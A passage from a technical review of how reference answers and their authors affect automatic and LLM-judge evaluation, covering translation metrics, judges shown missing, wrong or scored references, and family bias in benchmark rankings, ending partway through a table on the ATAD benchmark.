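The systems in these studies are now several generations old. In translation, the newest evidence suggests that the human reference is often no longer the best translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined three years of WMT results in which annotators had marked errors in the human reference as well as in the competing systems' output. In 2022 and 2023 the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it did not rank first in any of the three pairs examined. It came second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, while the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth out of 19.

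The language pairs changed from year to year, so a trend is hard to see. Only English to German appears in all three years, and its best reference ranked first in the first two years and sixth in the third. The share of reference passages with at least one marked error ranged from 19% to 87% across pairs, partly because some annotators were stricter than others.

Kim and colleagues also tested how metrics respond to errors in a reference. They took 705 English passages with human-corrected translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged these references in seven ways, such as adding typos, inserting negations or swapping names. Their main measure, the violation rate, keeps the machine translation fixed and changes only the reference:

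ν = (1/N) Σ 1[M(hᵢ, rᵢ) < M(hᵢ, r̃ᵢ)]

Here N is the number of passages, hᵢ is a machine translation, rᵢ is the clean reference, r̃ᵢ is the damaged one and M is the metric's score. The bracket is 1 if the translation scores higher with the damaged reference than with the clean one, and 0 otherwise. A rate of 0.27 means that this happened for 27% of the translations.

For every kind of damage except swapped names, six of the seven, no metric's average rate exceeded 0.14. The table also shows how often the damage changed which of two systems came out ahead. The experiment ranked nine translation systems, giving 36 pairs, in each of the three languages.

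| Metric | How it works | Violation rate, swapped names | Pairs reversed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Counts shared runs of characters | 0.98 | 6 to 8 |
| BERTScore | Compares numerical representations of words | 0.95 | 5 to 7 |
| UniTE | Trained neural model | 0.65 | 4 to 5 |
| XCOMET | Trained neural model | 0.27 | 2 to 3 |
| MetricX-24 | Trained neural model | 0.23 | 1 to 3 |

A metric can have a low violation rate even when the damage affects its scores. chrF had a rate of zero when the reference was in the wrong language, because its scores for the translations fell by 40 points on average, even though the translations had not changed. A metric that ignored the reference would also have a rate of zero. The number of reversed pairs is more informative for comparing systems.

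Swapping a name in the reference raised chrF scores by an average of 43 points out of 100, although it should have lowered them slightly by removing a few matches. One published example may explain the rise, because the swap seems to have started from another translation of the same sentence. The clean German reference begins "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist" ("when it is charged"). The version with the swapped name is worded differently and begins "Weber aufgeladen", with a surname where the German for "fully" would make sense.

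If that happened throughout the dataset, the high violation rates may come mostly from the change of wording and show little about whether metrics detect wrong names. The reversed pairs would still be worrying, because they would mean that the ranking of systems depends on which translation is used as the reference.

A smaller test used errors made by human translators. Kim and colleagues took 288 passages from the 2024 English-to-German data where one of the two human translations had no marked errors, and scored that translation against the other. Its average chrF score was 59.9 when the other translation was also error-free and 52.2 when the other had errors. But COMETKiwi, a metric that doesn't use references, also gave the second set lower scores, averaging 0.895 compared with 0.963 for the first. At least some of the drop is therefore probably because those passages were harder to translate.

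### The case for keeping references

A reference can supply context that a single source sentence lacks, such as who a pronoun refers to or what a term meant earlier in the document. Ma and colleagues point out that raters who have a reference don't need to know the source language, and that rating from the source alone is harder and takes much longer. Raters also vary in how well they know the source language, which can make their scores inconsistent.

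References may also help raters agree, although the evidence is thin. In the 2016 experiment, raters who shared a reference had an average kappa of 0.373 when near misses counted as partial agreement, compared with 0.336 for raters who used the Chinese source. But Fomicheva and Specia took higher agreement among raters with the same reference as a sign of bias, because people who see the same reference may make the same mistakes. *REBEAL* cites Ma and colleagues both for the claim that good references improve agreement and as further evidence of reference bias. Ma and colleagues did not test whether good references improve agreement, and they found no significant evidence of reference bias.

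Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, accept that references are useful but argue that translations must ultimately be judged against the source. A translation is faithful if it preserves the meaning of the source, and a reference records only one translator's reading of that meaning. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", for example, it is unclear whose proposal was rejected. If the reference translator makes it Mohan's, comparison with that reference may penalise a more faithful translation that keeps the ambiguity.

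Many metrics now use both the source and the reference, so Gain and colleagues tested which affects the score more. They took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. With COMET, a widely used neural metric, the average score fell from 0.882 to 0.840 when the source was wrong and to 0.446 when the reference was wrong, a drop about ten times as large. Newer metrics were more balanced, with a wrong reference lowering the score 1.50 times as much as a wrong source for XCOMET and 1.34 times as much for MetricX-24. The MetricX-24 ratio also varied with the direction of translation, from 1.68 into English to 0.99 out of English.

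A metric that is given the source therefore won't necessarily rely on it. But an unrelated sentence is an extreme replacement, and the test can't show how a metric would treat two valid references with different wording. Relying mainly on the reference may also be sensible if the reference is good and the metric is bad at comparing texts across languages.

Some evidence suggests that language-model judges have this weakness. Gain and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 compared translation systems with an accuracy of 0.891 when it saw only the reference and the translation. Adding the source lowered its accuracy to 0.876. Gain and colleagues see this as a failure to reason across languages, and they think developers should fix it rather than leave the source out. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current judge may make better use of the source.

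## What language-model judges do with a reference

A metric such as BLEU measures only how closely an answer matches the reference. A language-model judge also has information from its training, which may agree or conflict with the reference. A reference can correct the judge's mistakes, cause new ones or make little difference.

### Judging without a reference

Language-model judges tend to rate an answer generously when they have nothing to compare it with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and the same judge sometimes gave the same answer different ratings. The paper's explanation is that most answers look strong in isolation.

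Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they also tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference. In the most extreme setting, adding a reference reversed 85% of the judges' decisions. Where human labels were available, they generally supported such reversals. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala advise developers to test a judge on a sample with references before relying on it without them.

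### Questions the judge cannot answer

Judges accept wrong answers partly because they don't know the right ones. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers for the study, spending about an hour on each question. In one, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the question is how the lease affects its accounts after nine months. The answer is an expense of $7,875, of which the company has yet to pay $4,875.

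The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' chatbot test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the experts, using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance). It separates the questions that the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

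| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges were reliable only on questions they could answer. A human reference removed most of the difference in reliability between those questions and the ones they couldn't answer. When each model judged questions it had answered correctly, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references matched the larger GPT-4o without them. On questions each had got wrong, Qwen did far better.

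The fourth column gives results for Zheng and colleagues' method of showing the judge its own solution as the reference. This helped when the solution was right, but when it was wrong, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts fell from 0.30 to 0.16. The margins of error are wide enough that this drop may be due to chance.

Other work supports the main result. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models could judge answers accurately with a reference even when they had answered the question wrongly themselves. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes open models that graded German criminal-law cases without a sample solution or marking scheme. Their marks barely correlated with human marks.

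These judges are old, and current models would get many of the finance questions right, but that probably moves the problem to harder questions instead of removing it. Newer judges seem consistent when they have a good reference. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were both given a verified answer and a worked solution, and they agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 97.6% of 2,634 responses. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, though, because both judges would tend to repeat any mistake in the solution they shared.

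### Instructions for using the reference

The finance questions have right answers, but *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, by Shi, Liu and colleagues, tested references on more open-ended tasks, such as following instructions, holding a conversation and summarising to a user's specification. Its five datasets contained 1,385 comparisons in total, each with a human label for the better answer. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 weaker models judged the answers.

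RefMatch, one of the two reference-guided prompts described earlier, asks which answer is closer to the reference. The other, RefEval, asks which answer better follows the user's instruction and explains how to use the reference to decide. The researchers also tried an older pair of prompts and reran everything with GPT-4o judging against its own references.

| Prompt | Reference shown | 11 weaker judges | GPT-4o as judge |
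|---|---|---|---|
| Older prompt | No | 72.5% | 83.2% |
| Older prompt | Yes | 74.8% | 84.8% |
| New reference-free prompt | No | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% | 87.6% |

With the older prompt, adding a reference improved the weaker judges by 2.3 points. RefEval improved them by 5.4 points over the new reference-free prompt. RefEval and that prompt are almost identical apart from the instructions about the reference, so most of the gain should come from the reference and those instructions. References also helped when judges scored one answer at a time, raising the weaker judges from 67.8% to 73.6%.

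Weaker judges usually gained the most. Mistral Nemo rose from 63.7% to 73.2% and Llama 3.1 8B from 71.8% to 79.4%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen 2.5 14B fell slightly, from 83.3% to 82.4%. The quality of the reference made more difference for a strong judge. On four of the datasets, references from Tulu 2 7B, a small and fairly weak model, raised Llama 3.1 70B from 83.2% to 83.4%, while GPT-4o's raised it to 85.6%. Qwen 2.5 7B did nearly as well with the weak references (73.1%) as with GPT-4o's (73.5%), up from 71.0% with none.

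This fits the finance results. A reference helps most when it contains something the judge would not have worked out alone, and even a mediocre answer can help a weak judge.

### What matching the reference can and cannot show

Most of the weaker judges' improvement seemed to come from looking for resemblance, but RefMatch requires more than that. Under its prompt, matching words or format don't count if the answer fails to do what the user asked. The judge must also work out which features of the reference are essential to the task. A judge that follows these rules is assessing quality to some extent.

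The GPT-4o results are another reason for caution, since RefMatch lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 84.6%. GPT-4o had written the reference itself, so the reference added little new information, and the instruction to look for similarity probably led it to give less weight to better evidence.

Neither prompt's success rules out reference bias. Reference bias is a change in score when quality stays the same, so it should be easiest to see between two equally good answers, and the datasets contain few such pairs. Shi and colleagues left out ties, kept only the summarisation comparisons on which every annotator agreed, and dropped brainstorming and open-ended questions from one dataset. The quality gap, ΔQ in the earlier model, was usually large, so even a judge that gave a substantial bonus for resemblance could pick the right winner most of the time.

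References also made the judges agree with one another more often, in 81.4% of comparisons versus 76.6% without a reference. Some of this increase comes from more judges being right. The rest could come from shared information or shared bias, and the agreement rate doesn't show how much comes from each. Fomicheva and Specia faced the same problem with human raters.

RefEval makes a bias more likely by instructing the judge to discourage content in an answer that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output". Under this rule, an answer could lose for including a useful fact that the reference leaves out.

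The rule may still have raised accuracy on these datasets. One of them, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 pairs in which the worse answer strays from the instruction but has an attractive feature, such as an engaging tone or neat formatting. RefEval raised the weaker judges' accuracy on it from 67.8% to 74.9%. Across all five datasets, their accuracy was 79.1% with RefEval and 75.2% with a variant prompt that compared excess content against the instruction instead of the reference. But the two prompts differ in other ways, so the rule's own effect is unknown.

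Other evaluations use nearly the opposite rule. *Judging the Judges* (2024) told its human graders to accept "December 20, in Paris" when the question asked only for the date, provided the extra detail was not wrong. The judges in *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, give credit for legally sound departures from the model solution. This is fairer to good alternative answers, but the judge must be able to recognise them. The finance results suggest that judges are bad at this when they don't know the subject, which is when they most need the reference.

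### References with mistakes

Krumdick and colleagues also tested wrong references. They changed the final answer in the human references but kept the style, then compared the edited references with several alternatives on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The table shows the five judges' agreement with the experts.

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 |
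| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

An unrelated reference did no harm, but a plausible wrong one was much worse than none, mostly because it led judges to reject correct answers. The gap between human references and verified GPT-4o references was within the margin of error. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it, and that developers can use verified model-written references. This conclusion applies to marking answers right or wrong, and the experiment did not test whether GPT-4o's references favoured answers in GPT-4o's style.

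References need checking. MT-Bench supplies references written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of the 40 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Correcting references can help strong judges too. A member of Shi and colleagues' team rewrote 23 of the GPT-4o references for LLMBar-Adversarial without seeing the answers being compared, and GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. Part of that rise comes from selection, because the team chose cases GPT-4o had judged wrongly. But GPT-4.1 and two open models also gained nearly two points each.

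Answer keys written by experts can have gaps as well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each of which might take a world expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. After the final runs, the researchers found that two of the questions didn't state a convention, so their key accepts the different conventions the AI systems used. A grader whose key allowed only one convention could have marked a correct answer wrong.

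This grading did not use a language-model judge. Chandra and colleagues considered using one to check whether two formulas were equivalent, but decided that it would add another source of error, so they rewrote the questions to have numerical answers. This ruled out mistakes by a judge, but the key could still be incomplete, and a judge that followed the key faithfully would have had the same problem.

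Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose a key is right on 95% of questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right on 70% of questions, errors in the key cause about one in ten of the mismatches between them. If the system is right on 98%, errors in the key cause about seven in ten. The audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* suggests that some tests are already close to the second case. Human translations used as references have similar problems.

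A reference can also be correct but incomplete. Feng and colleagues found that judges relying only on references gave low scores to correct answers that the references had left out. They point out that averaging several judges' verdicts doesn't help, because every judge's reference has the same gap.

### References with scores attached

Some prompts tell the judge what score the reference deserves, for example by labelling it "Score 5". Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how this affects the scores judges give other answers. They used 4,781 answers that people had scored from 1 to 5. Each task came with a reference worth 5, and the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write and check others that deserved 1, 2, 3 or 4. Five judges then scored the same answers with different references.

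When the reference itself deserved a score of 1 to 4, three of the judges (DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models) tended to give the answers scores close to that one. A reference that deserved a 5 didn't pull scores towards 5 in the same way, and it gave the best or close to the best agreement with human scores.

The top-scoring reference still changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores compared with using no reference, roughly twice as many as listing the scoring criteria in reverse order did. These changes brought the scores closer to those people gave, so a large change in scores isn't enough to show that a reference has misled the judge.

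The pull of the lower-scoring references is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues changed the score and the text together. A reference scored 2 is also a worse piece of writing than one scored 5. Attaching different scores to the same text would show how much of the effect comes from the number alone. Either way, this is a different problem from a bonus for resemblance. If a reference pulls every answer towards the same score, it will distort a system's average score more than its rank.

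### Judges that overrule the reference

Judges sometimes reject the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that some of their judges recognised a wrong reference, ignored it and graded the answer correctly. *Judging Against the Reference*, by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, studied this behaviour systematically with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions.

For each question, the researchers replaced the correct reference with a false one. In a random swap, they used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, "Shere Khan" became "Bing Russell". In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a more believable mistake, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The researchers also prepared two answers to each question, a true one and one that agreed with the false reference. A judge scored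 a point for accepting an answer that matched the reference it was given, or for rejecting one that didn't.

Random swaps had the largest effects on SciQ, a set of science questions. GPT-4o scored 98.5% with the original references and 49.8% with random swaps, while GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible swaps were easier for judges to follow, and GPT-4o scored 77.1% with those. Lee and colleagues say that judges disregard the reference when it conflicts with their own knowledge, but their detailed results for random swaps on SciQ suggest something more complicated.

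| Judge, shown a false reference | Accepts the true answer | Accepts the answer that matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical judge using only the reference | 0% | 100% |
| Hypothetical judge using only its own knowledge | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.9% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 92.7% |

GPT-4o rejected most answers, both the true ones and those that matched the reference, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. If it had ignored the reference, it would have accepted the true answers. A judge that rejects everything scores exactly 50% on this test. Llama 3.3 70B came closer to relying on its own knowledge. The small Qwen model mostly accepted answers that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge.

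Several other results support the idea that prior knowledge causes these conflicts. The judge's accuracy hardly changed when the false reference was its own mistaken answer. Accuracy fell more when the false reference named a famous person, and less when the question was about facts that change quickly, which a model probably knows less firmly.

Changing the prompt gave mixed results. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason before answering increased the drop to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the reference. Yet models trained to reason often did better than similar models without that training. Qwen3 30B fell to 49.3% on SciQ, while its reasoning version fell only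 to 85.2%.

The study's main limitation is that it gives a judge a good score for following a false reference. Lee and colleagues defend this by arguing that facts change and an answer key may be more recent than the judge's training. A judge is mistaken if it overrules an up-to-date key because of outdated training, but it should overrule a key that is simply wrong. Krumdick and colleagues' experiment used expert opinion as the standard, so a judge that followed a wrong reference counted as failing.

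GPT-5's result is therefore reassuring only when the references are right. Yeadon and colleagues' judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave correct physics answers much lower marks when shown a false solution. GPT-5's result may also help explain why Lee and colleagues' findings differ from these, since newer models may follow references more closely.

If so, newer judges could worsen one kind of reference bias. When the reference contains a mistake, a judge like GPT-4o tends to reject both answers that share the mistake and answers that avoid it, which lowers every system's score. A judge like GPT-5 accepts answers that share the mistake and rejects correct ones. That favours any system that has learned the reference author's errors, as a student of that author might.

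### What decides the outcome

On a question with one right answer, the outcome depends mostly on whether the reference or the judge is more likely to be correct, and on which one the judge follows when they conflict. GPT-4o answered 68% of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions correctly, and experts had written and checked the references, so GPT-4o should follow them when judging. On their MT-Bench questions, GPT-4o was right 75% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 85% of the time, but only 25 of GPT-4's 40 references (62.5%) were sound, so either judge would often have been right to overrule the reference.

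A developer rarely knows these percentages in advance, but can estimate them by having experts check a sample of the references and a sample of the judge's own answers. Telling the judge to rely only on the reference makes sense if the references are better than the judge's own answers, and does harm if they are worse.

When a task has many good answers, even a correct reference can mislead. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in text written by language models and varied only what the judges could see. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching errors and to leaving correct text alone. A score of 0.5 is chance. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. On news summaries, a judge that saw a correct reference summary instead of the article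 scored 0.552, no better than when it saw neither.

Giving the judge the article improved its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The judge probably treated differences from the reference as errors, although two good summaries of an article can select different facts. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference did help on questions with a single answer.

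The form of the guidance matters for open-ended tasks too. *SoK* describes an experiment on German law exams in which GPT-5 agreed with human graders more when it had the grading scheme than when it had a sample solution, and most when it had both. A sample solution follows one line of argument, while a grading scheme can state what an answer needs without prescribing the argument.

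## How the author of the reference changes the ranking

Most of the experiments on language-model judges changed what the reference contained. If several models can each write a usable reference, does the choice of author change which system ranks first?

*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of how the author of the reference changes the ranking. In this benchmark for Khmer, the official language of Cambodia, a program rather than a judge scores each answer, largely by how much text it shares with 18,274 references written by language models.

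### How the scorer works

A native speaker wrote 50 questions on Cambodian school subjects, such as why Tonle Sap Lake changes size between the dry and rainy seasons. Nine models, each from a different family, wrote 29,321 short answers. Filters for format, length, duplicates and keywords left 18,274 to use as references, about 365 per question. The benchmark ranks 19 models, including the nine that wrote the references.

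The score is the average of three parts, which the benchmark calls fluency (F), truthfulness (T) and helpfulness (H). For fluency, the program breaks an answer into every run of one to ten characters and looks each one up in the references. Leaving aside a deduction for long answers,

F ∝ Σ p(g)

where g is a run of characters in the answer and p(g) is the share of the question's references that contain it. Truthfulness is roughly the share of the answer made up of three-character runs that occur in at least 2% of the references. Despite its name, it doesn't check facts. Helpfulness depends on keywords taken from the native speaker's own answers, so the model-written references have no effect on it.

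Two-thirds of the score therefore directly measures resemblance. An answer that explains the lake correctly in unusual words can get full marks for helpfulness and still lose points on the other two parts.

### Replacing one family's references

For the main experiment, Loem and colleagues built smaller sets of 40 references per question, ten from each of four families. They then replaced one family's ten references with ten from an outside family and rescored the same answers. As a control, they added references from the same outside family but removed a different family's references instead of the first family's.

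When a model's family was removed from the reference set, the model's score fell by about 0.03 to 0.05. The control replacements changed scores by less than 0.01. The answers stayed the same, so their quality can't explain the drop. Helpfulness also stayed the same, so the average of the other two parts of the score must have fallen by 1.5 times as much, or about 0.045 to 0.075.

This effect is easy to produce with a small set of references. With only 40 references, a phrase that appears in one of them passes the 2% threshold for truthfulness. Ten references from one model are enough to push many of the phrases it uses often past that threshold.

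Even models that had written no references fell relative to models from other families when their own family's references were removed. The effect was strongest for GPT, Gemini and Claude. This suggests that a model benefits from its family's references even when it wrote none of them. The removed references are unlikely to have simply been better than the rest, since losing better references should have hurt every family.

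The experiment can't show whether the members of a family share phrasing, facts or mistakes. Loem and colleagues did not check every reference. In a separate audit of Khmer answers that had passed the filters, they judged only 52% of those from Google's Gemma 4 31B to be valid. Some of a family's bonus may therefore come from its models repeating the same errors.

### Why the ranking looks stable anyway

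The main leaderboard leaves out each model's own references when scoring it. Loem and colleagues also calculated the scores with those references included. This raised the scores of the nine models that wrote references by up to 0.04 and changed eight of the 19 ranks, including all of the top six.

| Model | Wrote references? | Score without own references | Score with own references | Change in rank |
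|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | No | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 to 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.853 | 0.853 | 2 to 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 0.846 | 0.887 | 3 to 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 0.837 | 0.837 | 4 to 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0.832 | 0.857 | 5 to 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 0.815 | 0.859 | 6 to 3 |

In all three model families, the model that wrote references overtakes a newer one that did not. This change would lead someone using the benchmark to pick a different model as the best.

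Yet the usual measure of agreement between rankings barely registers the change. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where d is the number of places a model moves and n is the number of models. Here the squared moves add up to 30 and n is 19, so ρ is 0.97. Loem and colleagues report similar figures when they vary the reference set in other ways. Rankings based on samples of 40 to 160 references per question correlated with the full ranking at 0.95 or above, even when a single family had written the whole sample.

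These correlations are high because the 19 models' scores range widely, from 0.280 to 0.875, and a bonus of 0.04 can't lift a weak model past a strong one. But the top six models' scores span only 0.060, so the same bonus can change their order.

The scorer's agreement with human ratings follows the same pattern. A native speaker rated 240 answers from four leading models and two small ones without knowing which model wrote each one. The scorer agreed with the rater 97.4% of the time when comparing a leading model's answer with a small model's, but only 59.8% of the time when comparing answers from two leading models, where guessing would give 50%. Across all six models, the scorer's ranking still correlated with the rater's at 0.94.

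The scorer can therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones, but it gives very little information about which strong model is best. Who wrote the references matters most among the strong models. The human ratings don't settle whether Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs first or third, because none of the six rated models had written references. The only rater had also written the questions and the keyword rules.

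The scoring method comes from an earlier Japanese benchmark, which seemed to show that it hardly matters who writes the references. In *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025), Imajo, Hirano and colleagues had three models write a million answers each to every question and kept 1,000 references per question. Scores based on one model's references correlated above 0.999 with scores based on all three, and they concluded that the reference set doesn't depend heavily on any single model.

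But even with a correlation this high, one model could still receive a bonus as large as the one found in Khmer. Suppose 50 models have scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one model in the middle gains 0.04. The correlation between the old and new scores would still be about 0.9996. To detect an author's advantage, researchers need to look at the author's own score, as they did in the Khmer experiment.

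Imajo and colleagues also noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.93) and GPT-4o (0.86) scored higher than the reference set itself (0.85). They took this as a sign that the references capture a range of good answers instead of one standard to copy. The component scores give a simpler explanation. Claude's lead came entirely from the keyword rules, where it scored 0.883 and the references scored 0.505. Its average on the two overlap components was slightly below the references'.

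### Two teachers and two verdicts

An older study of summarisation shows how changing the author of the reference can affect a comparison of training methods. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained the small model BART to summarise news articles. All the students began by learning to imitate about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5. Some then continued with supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's summaries. Others used contrastive learning, in which a teacher ranks several candidate summaries and the student learns to make the higher-ranked ones more likely, much as in preference optimisation.

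Liu and colleagues measured each student's word overlap with GPT-4's summaries and, separately, with GPT-3.5's. These are the ROUGE-1 scores, which count shared single words:

| Teacher and training method | Overlap with GPT-4's summaries | Overlap with GPT-3.5's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, fine-tuning | 63.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4, contrastive | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuning | 59.5 | 62.0 |
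| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 57.6 | 61.4 |

The student that had copied GPT-4 beat its contrastive counterpart by 4.6 points when GPT-4 wrote the references, and trailed it by 0.7 when GPT-3.5 wrote them. The 0.7-point gap is too small to mean much on its own, but the students' summaries were the same in both comparisons, so the change of references alone erased the 4.6-point lead.

Human experts compared the two GPT-4 students directly on 50 articles, without a reference. They preferred the contrastive student by 39 to 17, counting a tie as a win for both, although the other student's summaries overlapped more with GPT-4's. However, the experts had co-authored the paper, and they agreed with each other only 55% of the time.

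GPT-4 also disagreed with the experts when it judged without a reference. It preferred a contrastive student trained on summaries by Meta's Llama 2 to GPT-3.5, while the experts narrowly preferred GPT-3.5, by 28 to 25. GPT-4 was also unreliable in this study, changing its verdict about half the time when the two summaries swapped places. Liu and colleagues advised against relying only on language models to compare systems of similar quality.

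### What this implies for language-model judges

The Khmer benchmark and ROUGE both score overlap with the reference, so neither result shows how a language-model judge would respond to a change in the reference's author. In the formula S = Q + wR, the Khmer experiment shows that the resemblance R depends on the author's family. But an overlap scorer gives R a large weight w by design. A judge that largely ignores wording would have a small w, so the author might matter very little.

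The effect could also be larger with a judge that accepts the reference's mistakes, as GPT-5 usually did. Such a judge may give credit to an answer that makes the same mistake in completely different words, while an overlap scorer would mostly miss the match.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only the reference's author and measured whether a language-model judge then gave higher scores to models from the author's family. *Judging Against the Reference* swapped correct references for incorrect ones. Krumdick et al. and Shi et al. compared references by different authors, but neither checked whether GPT-4o's references raised the scores of GPT models.

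Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the Khmer design. They would need a fixed set of answers, references of equal quality from several families, and a judge from none of those families. They could then replace one family's references at a time, with the same kind of control, to see how much of the overlap effect remains.

### When the reference is an answer key

The author of an answer key can affect scores through the key's mistakes. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by keeping human-written questions and replacing only the answer key. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of seven models, so a typical model scores about 1. When a model's own answers became the key, its score rose by an average of 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding.

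This happens because models tend to repeat their mistakes. A model that always gave the same answers would score 100% against its own answer key, however many were wrong. Familiar wording mattered much less than shared errors in these tests. When Yuan and colleagues had each model paraphrase the human-written questions in its own style, its score rose by only 0.021 in mathematics and 0.006 in language understanding.

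The experiment shows that a model benefits from its own key, but it doesn't test whether other models in its family benefit too. Two other studies looked for a family advantage and reported none.

### Multiple-choice answers from different families

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether models can predict what a fictional character would do. Each of the 673 questions describes a situation and offers four responses, and the model must pick the one that fits the character. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the responses. Experts, who didn't know which family had written which draft, chose the best for each character and edited it where necessary. Gemini's drafts supplied the correct option for 497 questions, Claude's for 126 and GPT's for 50.

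If models recognise and prefer their own family's writing, Gemini models should do especially well on questions where Gemini wrote the correct option. Without the character's memories, they picked the correct option on 25.8% of these questions, compared with 25.9% for the other models and 25% for guessing.

With the memories, Gemini models were better than the others on all the questions, so Peng and colleagues compared the size of Gemini's lead. It was 21.7 percentage points when Gemini had written the correct option and 18.0 points when another family had. The difference of 3.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 8.7, which includes both zero and a substantial advantage. The corresponding differences for Claude and GPT were 0.2 and 0.3 points. Peng and colleagues warn that a non-significant result does not prove there is no difference.

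The benchmark's design also makes a source advantage hard to find. The wrong options are responses that suit other characters in the same situation, and they come from the same three families. Of the 497 questions with a correct option from Gemini, 486 also have at least one wrong option from Gemini, so recognising its style rarely reveals the answer. Because a model only has to choose a letter, it gets no credit for writing something that resembles the correct option. The results are good evidence that its authors' style has fairly little effect on scores in this multiple-choice test, but they provide little evidence about references for open-ended answers.

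### A family test that does not add up

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the model that writes the reference a larger role. In its benchmark, ATAD, a model writes short puzzles and their answers, such as a paragraph in which one sentence doesn't belong. Four models wrote 700 puzzles each, and 12 models tried to solve them. The researchers measured family advantage as the average accuracy of the models in the author's family minus the average accuracy of all the others.

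They report differences between −0.57 and 2.00 percentage points and conclude that no family has an advantage. But applying their formula to the accuracies in the paper gives very different results, as the third column shows.

| Author of the puzzles | Reported family advantage | Recalculated advantage | Lead on own puzzles minus average lead on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.53 | +13.9 | +6.4 |
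| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.24 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.00 | −9.1 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.57 | +4.3 | +7.3 |

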